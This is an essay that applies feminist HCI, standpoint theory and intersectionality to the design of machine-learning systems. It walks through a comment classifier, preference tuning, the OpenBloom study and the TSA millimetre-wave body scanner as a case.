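# Feminist HCI as a Method for Designing Machine-Learning Systems

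## Feminist theory of knowledge and how a machine-learning system is built

Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. Its researchers watch people at work, interview them, and build and test prototypes of things like phone menus and voice assistants. Feminist HCI applies feminist theory to this research and design. Shaowen Bardzell, an HCI researcher, set out its first agenda in 2010. Its practitioners examine their own social position, analyse who holds power over a technology, and answer to the people it affects. They developed these commitments for interfaces and products. In machine learning, developers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so many of the important choices are about other things, such as how to label the examples and which number training should minimise.

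Feminist scholars had long before that been asking who built a technology, for whom, and with whose values, as Wagman and Parks (2021) put it in *Beyond the Command*. One of their examples is the washing machine. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan estimated that housewives spent 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964, and that by the 1980s they washed ten times the weight of laundry that the previous generation had. An engineer who counts minutes per load would call the machine a success, but someone who starts from the weekly workload of the person doing the washing would not. Feminist theorists of knowledge have tried to explain why the starting point makes such a difference.

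### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory is the view that all knowledge comes from some social position and that inquiry starting from marginalised lives can reveal what dominant views miss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* uses an example from the philosopher Terri Elliot. One person sees the entrance to a building, while another, who uses a wheelchair, looks at the same place and sees stairs and no ramp. Only the wheelchair user has much reason to ask why the architect put stairs there.

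Standpoint theory descends from Hegel, who argued that the relation between master and slave makes better sense from the slave's side, and from Marx, who thought the same of workers and owners. Feminist thinkers adapted it in the 1970s. The philosopher Sandra Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, explains it through the sociologist Dorothy Smith's account of housework. Smith argued that starting from women's lives reveals that societies give women the job of caring for bodies and cleaning the places where those bodies live. This frees men in ruling groups to work with abstract concepts, and the better women do the job, the less those men see it as work. Some theorists then treat it as natural, as sociobiologists did when they called altruism natural in females. Starting from women's lives also raises two questions that rarely occur to anyone on the men's side: why one group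 cares for bodies while another does mental work, and how that division affects the economy, the state and the family.

For Harding, marginalised lives supply the problems and the research agenda, but the answers may lie elsewhere, often in the conduct of people who make policy. Starting from these lives does not guarantee a good account. Nor does a researcher have to live the life she starts from. Hegel, for example, was not a slave, but he analysed the relationship between master and slave from the slave's perspective.

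Some advantages of position are uncontroversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* points out that car mechanics know better than car owners what is wrong with a car. Standpoint theorists make the same sort of claim about a more contentious subject, the arrangements that keep a group subordinate. They likewise need to specify which position gives better knowledge, of what, compared with whom, and why. Feminist epistemologists do not claim that gender is relevant to whether two and two make four.

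### Situated knowledge and strong objectivity

Donna Haraway's *Situated Knowledges* (1988) criticises the idea that a scientific observer can see the whole world without having a body or a location, which she calls "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Her counterexamples show that what is seen depends on the eye or camera. A dog has few retinal cells for colour but a large part of its brain for smell. A space probe near Jupiter sends back digital signals, which people turn into colour photographs for coffee-table books. Each picks up some differences and misses others, and someone who knows how the eye or camera works can say which. Haraway uses the term "situated knowledge" for knowledge that is partial and comes from a particular place. It therefore has an owner whom others can hold to account for it, which they can't do with someone who claims to see from nowhere.

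She criticised relativism, the position that every view is as good as every other, just as strongly. A relativist claims to be everywhere equally, which she thought was the same trick and the same way of avoiding responsibility. She thought views from below were worth seeking because people there have a decent chance of seeing through the god trick. But she also warned other feminists that these views are not "innocent". The people who hold them can be wrong, and outsiders who claim to share them risk romanticising them.

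Harding argued that scientists are good at removing values that differ among themselves. If two laboratories run the same experiment and political values influence one of them, the results diverge and somebody notices. Repeating the experiment doesn't reveal a belief that every laboratory shares. Harding's standard of strong objectivity therefore requires researchers to examine their own background assumptions as well as the object studied. They must do so at every stage, from selecting problems through collecting and sorting data to deciding when to stop. Conventional method governs the testing of hypotheses, which happens after researchers have picked the problem and defined the key concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a modest example from archaeology, where researchers alert to gender studied netting, basketry and skeletal remains, and the wider evidence led the field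 to re-examine established hypotheses.

Positionality is the social position, experience and commitments from which someone knows or judges. Reflexivity is continually examining how one's positionality shapes one's work, and changing the work as a result. An engineer designing an online welfare form discloses some of her positionality if she writes in a report that she has a university degree and has never claimed welfare. She is reflexive if she then goes back through the form, asks which questions she included only because they seemed obvious to her, and removes some. Harding adds that this takes more than introspection, because people can study a research community most critically only from the perspective of lives that community has pushed to the margins. An engineer who reviews the form alone will therefore probably miss its worst questions.

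### Intersectionality

Intersectionality is the analysis of how systems of disadvantage such as racism and sexism combine to produce an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, developed the idea from court cases, including *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*. General Motors hired no Black women before 1964. During a later recession it laid off workers by seniority, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. Five Black women sued, arguing that the seniority system perpetuated the effects of past discrimination.

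The court considered the sex and race claims separately. General Motors had hired women before 1964, though those women were white, so the court found no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the same employer. They replied that theirs was not purely a race claim. The court would not let them combine the two claims because it feared that protected classes would multiply without end. Crenshaw concluded that, under this reasoning, the law protected Black women only as far as their experience coincided with that of white women or Black men. She acknowledges in a footnote that other courts had held that Title VII, the American statute on employment discrimination, does cover Black women.

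In *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, the court refused to let a Black woman represent all the women or all the Black employees at the firm, so she had to rely on figures for Black women alone. Black women had held between 0 and 2.2 per cent of first-level supervisory posts. The court said that promoting only two more would have brought the figure up to the expected level, and it declined to find a disparity. Crenshaw observed that the plaintiff could not have proved her case statistically with numbers that small. Anyone who measures a machine-learning system's errors on small groups defined by more than one trait, such as race and sex, has the same problem.

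### Objections to standpoint theory

Harding rejects the objection that, if all knowledge comes from a position, each group has its own truth and nobody can judge between them. She says that feminist and sexist claims conflict just as the claims that the earth is round and that it is flat do, and that someone who thinks some positions are better than others for starting an inquiry is not a relativist. Helen Longino and Susan Hekman pressed a sharper version of the objection, which philosophers call the bias paradox. They asked how anyone can judge the marginalised standpoint to be better if no standpoint is neutral.

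The philosopher Alison Wylie gives the most useful answer in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003). She treats objectivity as a family of virtues that a claim can have, such as fit with the evidence, internal coherence and explanatory power. People can check claims for these virtues without having a neutral standpoint, and can ask whether the people in a given position did better on a given project. This answer preserves standpoint theory, but whether a position gives people better knowledge depends on the case. A designer who says that the people affected by a system understand it better than its engineers do therefore needs some evidence about that system.

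Other critics object to the word "women". María Lugones and Elizabeth Spelman, among others, argued that the supposed standpoint of women was that of relatively privileged white women. Most standpoint theorists have accepted this criticism and now speak of many standpoints; Harding wrote that there is no typical woman's life to start from and that women's various lives conflict. But recognising many standpoints provides no rule for what to do when two marginalised groups want opposite things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes, of the postmodernist version of this criticism, that there is no logical place to stop dividing groups on these grounds.

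Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist ever gave automatic authority to the disadvantaged, though critics have accused them of it. She distinguishes a social location, which everybody has, from a standpoint, which people achieve by working out how their location shapes what they and others know, usually together and in the course of a political struggle. The wheelchair user at the foot of the stairs has a location, and she already knows something that the other visitor does not. She begins to have a standpoint when she and other disabled people find out who writes the building rules and why nobody consulted them.

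The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright argued in 2024 that if a standpoint has to be achieved, educated elites will decide who has achieved one, and they will choose people who already agree with them. He would drop the requirement and take a group's standpoint to be whatever most of its members would vote for. Kai Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, defends the requirement, arguing that a majority may have absorbed false beliefs about itself or about another marginalised group. Both worries seem sound, and designers face them whenever they have to choose between polling the people a system affects and working with an organisation that campaigns on their behalf.

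### How developers build a small text classifier

*Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design* (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023) describes one attempt to apply these ideas to machine learning. In workshops in 2021, participants worked with one feminist concept a day, asked which communities they felt accountable to, and designed speculative systems. The organisers report that discussion shifted from fairness towards justice, which is evidence about how designers talk. Seeing where the ideas would change a working system requires some knowledge of how developers build one.

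A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. A local newspaper might want one to hide abusive comments under its articles. The editors start with a complaint that the comments are vile, and someone has to turn it into the task of labeling each comment "abusive" or "not abusive". This step is **problem choice**, and it already rules out other responses, such as hiring a moderator or closing the comments.

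For **data collection**, the developers export 10,000 old comments from the archive, which has nothing from readers whom the abuse drove away years ago.

The next step is **annotation**. Three annotators (people who label or rank data) read each comment and label it using a page of instructions that defines abuse. They disagree about sarcasm, insults between friends, and whether a slur counts as abuse when the writer belongs to the group it names. **Aggregation** then combines their judgements into one label, here by majority vote, so a comment that one annotator found abusive and two did not is recorded as harmless.

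The developers set 1,000 comments aside for testing and train on the other 9,000. A simple classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a comment, and converts the sum into a probability $p$ that the comment is abusive. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is $-\log p$ for a comment labelled abusive and $-\log(1-p)$ for one labelled harmless. For a comment labelled abusive, the loss is about 0.1 if the program outputs 0.9 and about 2.3 if it outputs 0.1. The software averages the loss over all 9,000 comments, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats. Lowering that average is the **training objective**. A harm that appears in neither the labels nor the loss, such as silencing someone who was quoting abuse to complain about it, has no effect on the weights.

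**Evaluation** uses the 1,000 comments that the developers held back. If 100 of them are labelled "abusive" and the classifier flags 90 comments, 72 of them correctly, its precision, the share of flagged comments that are labelled abusive, is 72/90, or 80 per cent. Its recall, the share of comments labelled abusive that it flags, is 72 per cent. Its accuracy over all 1,000 is 95.4 per cent, though a program that never flagged anything would score 90 per cent. Low recall leaves the targets of abuse exposed, and low precision silences people who did nothing wrong, so an editor who chooses which figure to improve is also deciding which group's harm matters more.

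Harding's argument about shared beliefs applies to all of these figures. The same annotators, following the same instructions, produced both the training labels and the test labels. If they all think that politely worded racism is not abuse, the classifier will tend to reproduce their view, and doing so will not lower its score.

At **deployment**, the editors choose the score above which the classifier hides comments. A threshold of 0.5 catches more abuse than one of 0.9 but also hides more innocent comments. The editors also decide whether a person reviews the result and whether the commenter can appeal. Commenters learn to misspell insults to avoid detection. If the newspaper later retrains the classifier on readers' reports, it will have hardly any reports of comments the classifier hid, because readers never saw them.

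### Pretraining and preference tuning

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, involves the same sorts of choices on a much larger scale, and developers train it in more than one round. In pretraining, they gather an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the loss is $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token serves as the label, but people still choose and filter the text. The resulting model continues documents plausibly, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

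So developers train it further, usually beginning with examples of good answers. Then comes preference tuning. Annotators see two answers to the same request and pick the better one under the company's guidelines. In the classic version, developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns each answer a score $r$. They fit the scores so as to predict the choices:

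$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Annotators are expected to prefer each of two equally scored answers half the time, and to prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. They penalise it for drifting far from the starting model, because enough optimisation will produce answers that the reward model overrates. A later method, direct preference optimisation, fits the language model to the annotators' choices without a separate reward model. Some developers also have another AI model make some of the comparisons, using written principles. The standard form of each method uses one scale for everybody, even where annotators disagreed.

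A model of this sort can serve as a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which developers build many applications. The newspaper could rent access to one and write a paragraph of instructions about what counts as abuse, instead of collecting its 10,000 labels. Its editors would still depend on choices about data, annotators and objectives, but people at another company would have made those choices without this newspaper's readers in mind.

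## What feminist HCI proposes as a method

Bardzell's *Feminist HCI* (2010) is about interaction design, the work of deciding what people see, press and get back when they use a computer. Feminists in neighbouring fields such as architecture and industrial design had been criticising products for decades, but Bardzell thought interaction design had borrowed from them only piecemeal. The field still treated its central figure, the user, as genderless. Researchers routinely controlled for gender in usability tests, but they knew little about whether gender differences should change the software.

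Bardzell distinguishes critique-based contributions from generative ones. Researchers make critique-based contributions when they analyse a design, or the process behind it, to expose unintended consequences. They make generative contributions when they use feminist ideas while the design is still open, for example to find requirements or to set the criteria for judging a prototype. A researcher who showed that the newspaper's comment filter hides people who quote abuse to complain about it would be offering critique. Her work would be generative if, before anyone wrote the labelling instructions, she asked those people what the filter should do. Bardzell wanted more generative work because people in HCI build things, and she thought feminists could do more for them than "pointing out instances of sexism after the fact".

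### The six qualities

Bardzell proposes six qualities for designers to aim for and evaluators to look for: pluralism, participation, advocacy, ecology, embodiment and self-disclosure. She concedes that none is necessarily unique to feminism and that many were already familiar in HCI. In her account, having all six together makes a design feminist.

A design is pluralist if it resists any single, universal point of view. Whirlpool's "World Washer" instead assumed one model of washing, including the shape, weight and durability of the clothes, and the company had no direct contact with the people it hoped to sell to. In south India the machine destroyed saris, which are fragile and often mean a great deal to their owners. Bardzell thinks designers who claim universality also fail as scientists, because they impose Western habits they cannot justify. This is close to Harding's point about beliefs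 that every laboratory shares.

Her positive example is Rangoli, a phonebook for people in rural India who read little or not at all. The design team went to two villages and studied the small paper notebooks in which people kept phone numbers. They recorded which languages people wrote in and whether they ordered contacts alphabetically or in some other way, such as by place. The phonebook they designed has nine pages, each in its own colour, with nine icons on each page. Each contact is assigned a colour and an icon, so a user can reach any of 81 people by pressing two buttons.

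Participation means valuing processes in which users help to create and evaluate prototypes. Bardzell bases it on the claim that one knower can't stand in for another. Scientists who repeat an experiment assume the opposite, that anyone who collects and analyses similar data in the same way should get similar findings. Bardzell argues that much of design is not like this, and that designers and users who keep talking to each other reach insights they couldn't reach by experiment. She would keep usability testing and add participation. Her precedent is the participatory design movement that began in Scandinavia around 1970, in which projects such as Utopia brought workers into the design of the computer systems they would use. It is unclear how participatory Rangoli was by that standard. The team observed and interviewed villagers, but Bardzell does not describe them as having a say in the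 design.

Ecology means that designers consider a product's effects in the widest setting and on everyone it touches, including on how people live. Bardzell's example is the Hoosier cabinet, an American kitchen cabinet of the early twentieth century with a pull-out counter, a flour sifter and built-in storage. Household servants were leaving for factory jobs, and the manufacturer sold the cabinet to well-off families to make up for the loss. The cabinet made kitchen work more efficient, but Bardzell argues that it also tied women more closely to that work, so that the former mistress of the kitchen became its servant. Her evidence is an advertisement with the line "The best servant in your house" over a picture of a woman standing in front of the cabinet. This evidence is rather thin, since the servant in the slogan could well be the cabinet. Figures like those Cowan collected on laundry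 hours would better test whether the cabinet changed who did the work and for how long.

On embodiment, Bardzell wants designers to consider gender, sexuality, pleasure and emotion. This goes further than the critics who, since the 1980s, had objected to early HCI researchers treating the user as a processor of information. She gives no single product as an example, but points to research already under way on fun, food and spirituality. The designer of a period tracker, for example, would have to ask how a notification feels to someone who reads it during a meeting, as well as whether she can find the button she needs.

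Self-disclosure concerns the "ideal user" that every design assumes. Tax software, for example, assumes a certain knowledge of tax, a certain kind of income and a certain amount of spare time. People who roughly fit those assumptions find the software easy, and everyone else has to act as if they did. Bardzell thinks it naive to demand tax software that works for everybody, so she asks designers to make its assumptions visible so users can challenge them.

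Her example is Amazon's recommendations, which in 2010 often came with a link labelled "Fix this recommendation". A customer who clicked it saw which earlier purchase or page view had led to the suggestion, and could then rate the item, mark it as a gift, or tick a box to stop Amazon from using it. Bardzell studies gender and sexuality, and after she bought some books for her research, Amazon began to show her erotic fiction and photobooks, with pictures, on her office computer. She used the link to stop these recommendations. The link showed her which book had caused the problem, but not why Amazon associated that book with the others or what the company was trying to achieve by recommending anything.

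These examples show what each quality means, but they are weak evidence that the qualities work as a method. Bardzell does not report that the teams at Amazon or behind Rangoli used feminist theory. She explained what was good or bad about finished products, and she says she is clarifying an agenda that "seems already to be underway". By her own distinction, most of this is critique. To show that the qualities are generative, somebody would have to start a project with them and compare the result with what a competent team would have made without them.

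### The advocacy dilemma

Bardzell treated one quality, advocacy, as a problem. Designers usually start by finding out what people need now. If one woman in a household does all the cooking, a study of her needs will probably lead to a more efficient kitchen for one woman, and the product will help preserve that arrangement. But a designer who tries to change the arrangement may be imposing her own values on people who do not share them. Bardzell considered this dilemma central to computing in the home and in developing countries, and thought her field offered little practical guidance on it.

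She answers that feminist designers should try to bring about political emancipation while also questioning their own authority to say what an improved society is. She argues that participation makes this possible because it shares the authority and responsibility for such decisions, through dialogue, among everyone with a stake.

The manufacturer of the Hoosier cabinet could have invited homemakers to design it. They had just lost their servants and had dinner to cook, so they might well have asked for a larger counter and somewhere to keep the flour, and the cabinet would have been much the same. Nobody would have asked why the cooking fell to them unless the organisers had raised that question or had also invited the husbands and former servants. The designer normally chooses the participants and the question, and so makes much of the decision before the participants begin. Milanovich's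 worry about majorities that have absorbed false beliefs about themselves also applies here.

Participants may also disagree, and some have more power than others. Managers and workers can take part in the same workshop, but workers who lose the argument usually can't cancel the project. *Participatory AI* (2025), which argues for democratic participation in building AI, concedes that participation may not be enough when the imbalance of power is severe. In those cases, affected communities sometimes need tools for resisting a system, because designers keep advantages that workshops don't remove.

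Bardzell's own examples of advocacy do not help much with her dilemma. One of them, Nokia Life Tools, gave farmers in developing countries information matched to the weather and the crop cycle, so that they could grow more and judge prices better. The service may have been very useful to them, but she doesn't say whether farmers helped decide that higher productivity was the goal, which is the decision her dilemma is about.

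Her answer still seems partly right. Designers who talk to the people affected can find out that they have misjudged what those people want, which is the most common way of imposing values on somebody. But they must still choose between serving an arrangement and challenging it. Distributing responsibility is also risky, because a company can hold a few workshops and then say that the community chose the design. Haraway wanted knowledge to have an owner whom others could hold to account, and a decision that belongs to everybody in the room may have no such owner.

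### From qualities to a methodology

A year later, in *Towards a feminist HCI methodology* (2011), Shaowen Bardzell and Jeffrey Bardzell turned from the qualities of products to how research is conducted. They compared feminist social science with HCI at three levels: epistemology, methodology and method. An epistemology is a theory of knowledge, including who can have it. A method is a technique for gathering evidence, such as an interview. A methodology is an account of how research should be done, and it connects the other two by explaining which methods suit which questions and how to use them.

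The Rangoli study illustrates the difference between method, methodology and epistemology. The team's methods included interviews, which a marketing department would also use. Its epistemology, if someone had written it down, might have included the claim that villagers know things about keeping track of contacts that a phone engineer doesn't. Its methodology would cover questions such as whom to interview, whether the villagers could change the research question, and what the team owed them afterwards. Neither an interview nor an experiment is therefore feminist or unfeminist in itself. A designer who replaces her survey with a workshop has changed her method but may not have changed her methodology.

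Bardzell and Bardzell wrote when HCI researchers were taking on projects in sustainability and economic development, and so were making moral claims as well as scientific ones. They argued that feminists had found ways to pursue the two "together and with equal rigor", and closed by outlining a methodology for HCI that would do the same. On this view, good research has to succeed both scientifically and morally, and success in one does not make up for failure in the other. The engineer with the online welfare form could run a flawless experiment showing that a new layout halves the time claimants need, and still fail morally if the agency then uses the saving to ask them more intrusive questions. She would fail scientifically if she campaigned sincerely for claimants with a form that she never tested and that they can't complete.

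It is harder to say what a researcher should do when the aims conflict, for instance when a careful study finds that the layout a claimants' group campaigned for causes more errors. Wylie's list of virtues, such as fit with the evidence, at least gives the researcher grounds for reporting the finding. The moral commitment gives her reasons to take the finding to the group first and work out with them what went wrong.

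Researchers still disagree about how much methodology to demand. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) takes up the Bardzells' warning that HCI without an explicitly feminist paradigm may spread social inequities. It proposes nine commitments for the field, including accepting that researchers are not neutral and making research a safe space for participants, such as trans women and other transfeminine people. On the other side of a related debate, *Author response to commentaries on H is for Human* (2026) complains that qualitative researchers have "weaponised" methodology, particularly in the name of reflexivity, and points out that the 1992 paper *Faltering from Ethnography to Design* has no methodology section. It proposes that researchers give a "practically adequate" account of how they dealt with their participants to produce what they claim to know. This standard is compatible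 with most of what the Bardzells wanted, and it would exclude a paragraph that lists a researcher's identities when the paper never mentions them again.

### Citation without use

Many researchers cite the 2010 paper, but few do what it proposes. In *Bardzell's "Feminist HCI" Legacy* (2020), Shruthi Sai Chivukula and Colin Gray studied 70 papers that cited Bardzell and used the term "feminist HCI". They found that researchers had rarely used her frameworks and that most engagement with feminist theory was superficial. Requiring the term excluded the most casual citations, so engagement is probably weaker still across all the papers that cite her.

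There were exceptions. In 2016 Catherine D'Ignazio and colleagues drew on participation, advocacy and ecology in work on improving breast pumps. That year Casey Fiesler and colleagues also described how a community of fan-fiction writers, most of them women, had designed their own online archive. Chivukula has since proposed her own framework, *Feminisms through Design*, in which designers, researchers and teachers work out their own feminist position.

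Part of the reason may be that Bardzell offered the six qualities as the beginning of a conversation, without a procedure for applying them. This makes them much easier to cite in an introduction than to use in making design decisions. A team that wants to be pluralist cannot tell when it has done enough, or what to give up when pluralism conflicts with advocacy, as it will if some users hold views that the designers consider oppressive.

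### The intersectional correction

Black women in HCI raised the more basic objection that feminist HCI had left them out. *Intersectionality in HCI* (Rankin, Thomas and Joseph, 2020) begins with the 2015 Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing with 11,702 attendees. The organisers had clearly thought about diversity. Several of the main speakers were women of colour, and the venue had restrooms for nonbinary and transgender attendees. But none of the keynote speakers was a Black woman, and Black women had rarely given keynotes in earlier years. The Black Women in Computing reception had no refreshments because none of the more than 100 corporate sponsors had been willing to pay for them.

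Crenshaw's analysis of General Motors fits this case well. An organiser who checked the stage for women would have found some, and one who checked for people of colour would have found some too. Rankin and her co-authors ask how the organisers chose the speakers and who was present when they did, because a head count shows neither. They want HCI researchers to use intersectionality "with fidelity", by which they mean staying in community with Black women and with the critical literature instead of borrowing the word. Researchers had often fallen short of this. *Intersectionality Goes Analytical* (2022) cites a 2017 review by Schlesinger and colleagues, which found that much HCI work on identity considered one dimension at a time, such as gender or race.

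In *A Method to the Madness*, Erete, Rankin and Thomas (2023) write that feminist HCI is "devoid of Black women's voices and lived experiences" and risks reinforcing the position of white women. Bardzell's 2010 paper gives this criticism some support. She names Black feminism in her short history of the movement, but she summarises standpoint theory as a contrast between women's knowledge and men's, the wording that Lugones and Spelman had objected to. She mentions race and social class under ecology, as subjects to which designers should extend the idea later.

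Erete and her co-authors instead offer a five-step procedure called the intersectional analysis of power. Researchers begin with history and identify a "saturated site of violence", a place where several systems of oppression meet and do harm. They then work out which systems these are and who holds, or has held, power in them. Next they describe the "conceptual glue", the story that powerful people tell to justify what they do. After that they examine how Black people are controlled, surveilled, or pressured to behave in ways that others consider normal. Finally, they identify acts of resistance. A team can do most of this before it has a product in mind, whereas several of Bardzell's qualities describe a product or how it is made.

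The three researchers tried the procedure on a mobile app that Erete's team had designed with street outreach workers, who try to prevent violence in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Their evidence is an autoethnography, a study in which a researcher analyses her own experience, in this case of leading the project. This suits their argument that Black women are experts on their own lives. But because it relies on one researcher's retrospective account, it can't show whether another team would reach the same analysis, or whether doing the analysis at the start would have led to a different app.

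### Use in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still use the agenda mainly as background. *When Technologies Are Not Enough* (2025), a study of how domestic workers use and avoid online technologies, cites pluralism, ecology and advocacy in its review of earlier work. It credits Bardzell with extending intersectionality into technology design, which is generous given what Erete and her co-authors found missing.

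Feminist HCI is growing in East Asia despite some resistance. In *Legitimizing, Developing, and Sustaining Feminist HCI in East Asia*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe a lunch for about 30 people in Yokohama in 2025 that grew into a reading group of 102. They also report that feminism is politically sensitive in the region and that funding agencies often consider such research less technical than work on productivity. As a result, junior researchers have few senior ones to learn from.

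Sena and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing instructions in *A Guide and Evaluation of Feminist HCI Guidelines*, which collects guidelines scattered through the literature into a guide for interface designers. They evaluated the guide with the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard questionnaire approach that measures whether people find a tool useful and easy to use. Good scores would mean that designers are willing to use the guide. Finding out whether the resulting interfaces are better for their users would require a study of those users.

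*OpenBloom* (Hua, Daruka and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent application of feminist HCI to a language model. The researchers built an app that uses one of OpenAI's models to summarise an article about reproductive health and then write multiple-choice questions meant to make readers reflect on stigma. The 34 participants were all students, 27 of them women, with an average age of about 20. They tried the app with articles of their choice, filled in surveys and gave interviews, and eight people took part in focus groups. The researchers then used Bardzell's six qualities to interpret the results.

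Interviewees found nothing offensive in the questions, but many only rephrased facts from the article. On pluralism, participants noticed that questions about contraception assumed a person decides alone, although in many cultures families take part. On embodiment, they wanted wording such as "many people experience", which lets a reader think about her own body without feeling singled out. Hua and colleagues say they did not fully achieve participation or ecology, and they leave both to future versions. The surveys were more favourable than the interviews, and on average respondents agreed that the questions encouraged critical thinking. The study had a small group of students and no comparison app, so it is hard to know which result to trust.

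The six qualities helped the team describe what was wrong more precisely than a rating for "cultural sensitivity" would have, but they were less help in finding the cause. Hua and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the model, while acknowledging that their prompts were fairly simple. They had also chosen a scored quiz, in which each question has a correct answer, and this fits awkwardly with a design meant to resist any single point of view. The team could quickly replace the quiz or rewrite the prompts, but not change whatever the model had learned about who makes decisions on contraception as easily.

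## Why a trained model is harder to redesign than an interface

Developers who train their own model have more control over what it learns than the OpenBloom team had, but users still can't see much of what determines the result. The airport body scanner is a useful case because its screen had an obvious fault that looks easy to fix.

### The airport body scanner

In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, the media scholar and activist Sasha Costanza-Chock describes going through security at Detroit's airport in June 2017. Before reaching the scanner, Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and transgender and has a feminine appearance, already expected to be searched. The scanner uses millimetre waves, a kind of radio wave, to measure the shape of a body under clothing. The operator must first select "Male" or "Female", and usually selects "Female" for Costanza-Chock.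 A screen then shows a plain outline of a body, with yellow blocks where the software has found something unusual.

That day the operator had selected "Female", and the scanner marked Costanza-Chock's groin in yellow. If the operator had selected "Male", Costanza-Chock's breasts would have set off the alarm instead. The next step was a pat-down by a male or female officer, depending on the passenger's gender. A male officer announced loudly, in front of a line of travellers, that he would do it, and then a female officer asked what Costanza-Chock preferred. The honest answer would have been "neither", but the officers could not accept that, and the female officer did the search.

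This is one person's account, and its description of the machine's inner workings is partly inference. Costanza-Chock writes that low-paid online workers labelled the data, but cites general research on such work, not documents about this scanner. But the people who operate the scanners support the main point. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, held 12 discussion groups with Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers for its report *Aviation Security* (2022). Officers in every group had seen the machines raise frequent alarms for passengers who were transgender, wore religious headwear or had coarse hair. They said they looked at each passenger and pressed a blue or a pink button.

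### What a new screen would leave unchanged

A crude version of the scanner's logic shows how little the screen controls. Suppose the software takes a measurement $x_r$ at each region $r$ of the body and compares it with $\mu_{g,r}$, the typical value for the gender $g$ that the operator selected. It marks the region if

$$|x_r - \mu_{g,r}| > t_r$$

where $t_r$ is the difference that the developers decided to tolerate. The real software is surely more complicated. But in this version Costanza-Chock's chest exceeds the limit when $g$ is male and their groin exceeds it when $g$ is female, so neither button lets them through.

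The buttons set only $g$. If a designer adds a third one, the developers need a third set of typical values, but nonbinary people don't share a typical body shape. If she replaces both buttons with a single one marked "Scan", the developers need a comparison that works for everybody. They could raise $t_r$, but then the scanner might miss a weapon. They would have to retest it against TSA's detection standards, which set how often a machine must find prohibited items and how often it may raise a false alarm. GAO's Tina Won Sherman told Congress in *Aviation Security* (2023) that these standards are classified, so a passenger can't look them up. Whatever the developers do, someone in a sequinned top may still set off the machine, and an officer then has to decide who will search her.

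In June 2022 TSA clarified that officers could scan a passenger again with the other button if she told them they had chosen the wrong gender. This helps a transgender woman whose body fits the "Female" setting, but not Costanza-Chock. Changing the algorithm took longer. TSA (2022) announced that it had $18.6 million to develop, test and install a replacement. The manufacturer, Leidos, spent nearly a year on development and testing before it won the contract to upgrade more than 1,000 scanners, according to Defense Daily's *Leidos To Upgrade Airport Body Scanners With AI Technology*. By June 2023 TSA had installed the new algorithm, which doesn't need the blue and pink buttons, at about 340 airports.

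The pat-down still depended on gender. TSA's post-upgrade guidance, *Transgender Passengers*, assigns an officer of the gender the passenger appears to be, unless the passenger asks for another. In February 2025 TSA changed this rule too, which required no new software. According to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, the new rule bases pat-downs on the "biological sex" of both traveller and officer, and bars transgender officers from doing them. One such officer is suing, and says in *Mittereder v. Mullin et al Amended Complaint* (2026) that she can no longer do core parts of her job.

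### Six differences between models and interfaces

The scanner's buttons made one assumption visible, but inspecting the screen could not have revealed its trouble with hair. Officers told GAO that the machine could not adequately screen heavy braids, so some passengers, including Black women, set off alarms. Amazon's link showed Bardzell which book was to blame, while the passenger and the officer at the scanner see only a yellow block. In a trained model, assumptions about users are in the data and the objective, and they may become harder to find. Labelled images of real threats are scarce, and a 2026 paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, reports that TSA is exploring synthetic images for training and testing. Whoever generates those images will have to choose which bodies, hair and clothes they show.

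**Training optimises one number.** An interface designer can often give different people different settings, but a model's developers must combine people's views into one objective, much as they combine annotators' labels. With an airport scanner, a passenger who dreads being searched, the officer who has to carry out the search and an official worried about a missed weapon would each weigh a false alarm differently. An average also hides small groups. Suppose that 1 passenger in 200 is transgender, and that the scanner wrongly stops 90 per cent of transgender passengers and 25 per cent of everybody else. The overall rate is then 25.3 per cent. Cutting the rate for transgender passengers to 25 per cent would lower it by about a third of a percentage point, and developers could get the same improvement by cutting everybody else's rate by about a third of a point instead.

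**Developers can't tell from a specification how a model will behave.** They choose the training examples and the objective, then have to test what the model has learned. TSA wanted fewer pat-downs of sensitive areas, but preliminary tests of the new scanner software at two airports found more pat-downs of the groin. Officials told GAO that they had addressed this and that later tests found no statistically significant increase, but that result doesn't show the decrease TSA wanted.

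**Developers must define categories before they can count anything.** An interviewer can let passengers describe themselves and sort the answers afterwards. But anyone who wants to measure whether the new scanner still stops transgender passengers more often has to define who counts as transgender and record it. Removing the buttons did not solve this problem. Defector's *The TSA Has Thwarted My Anti-Groping Strategy* aptly calls the new system "outwardly genderless", since the software could in principle still sort bodies into two types without an operator's help. TSA had not collected data on the characteristics of the people it searched, citing limited resources, privacy and unreliable data. The privacy concern is serious. In May 2025 the government replaced "gender" with "sex" throughout TSA's regulations, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS promulgates final rule to replace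 "gender" with "sex" in TSA regulations* (2025) records, and some passengers would understandably not want the agency to keep such a list.

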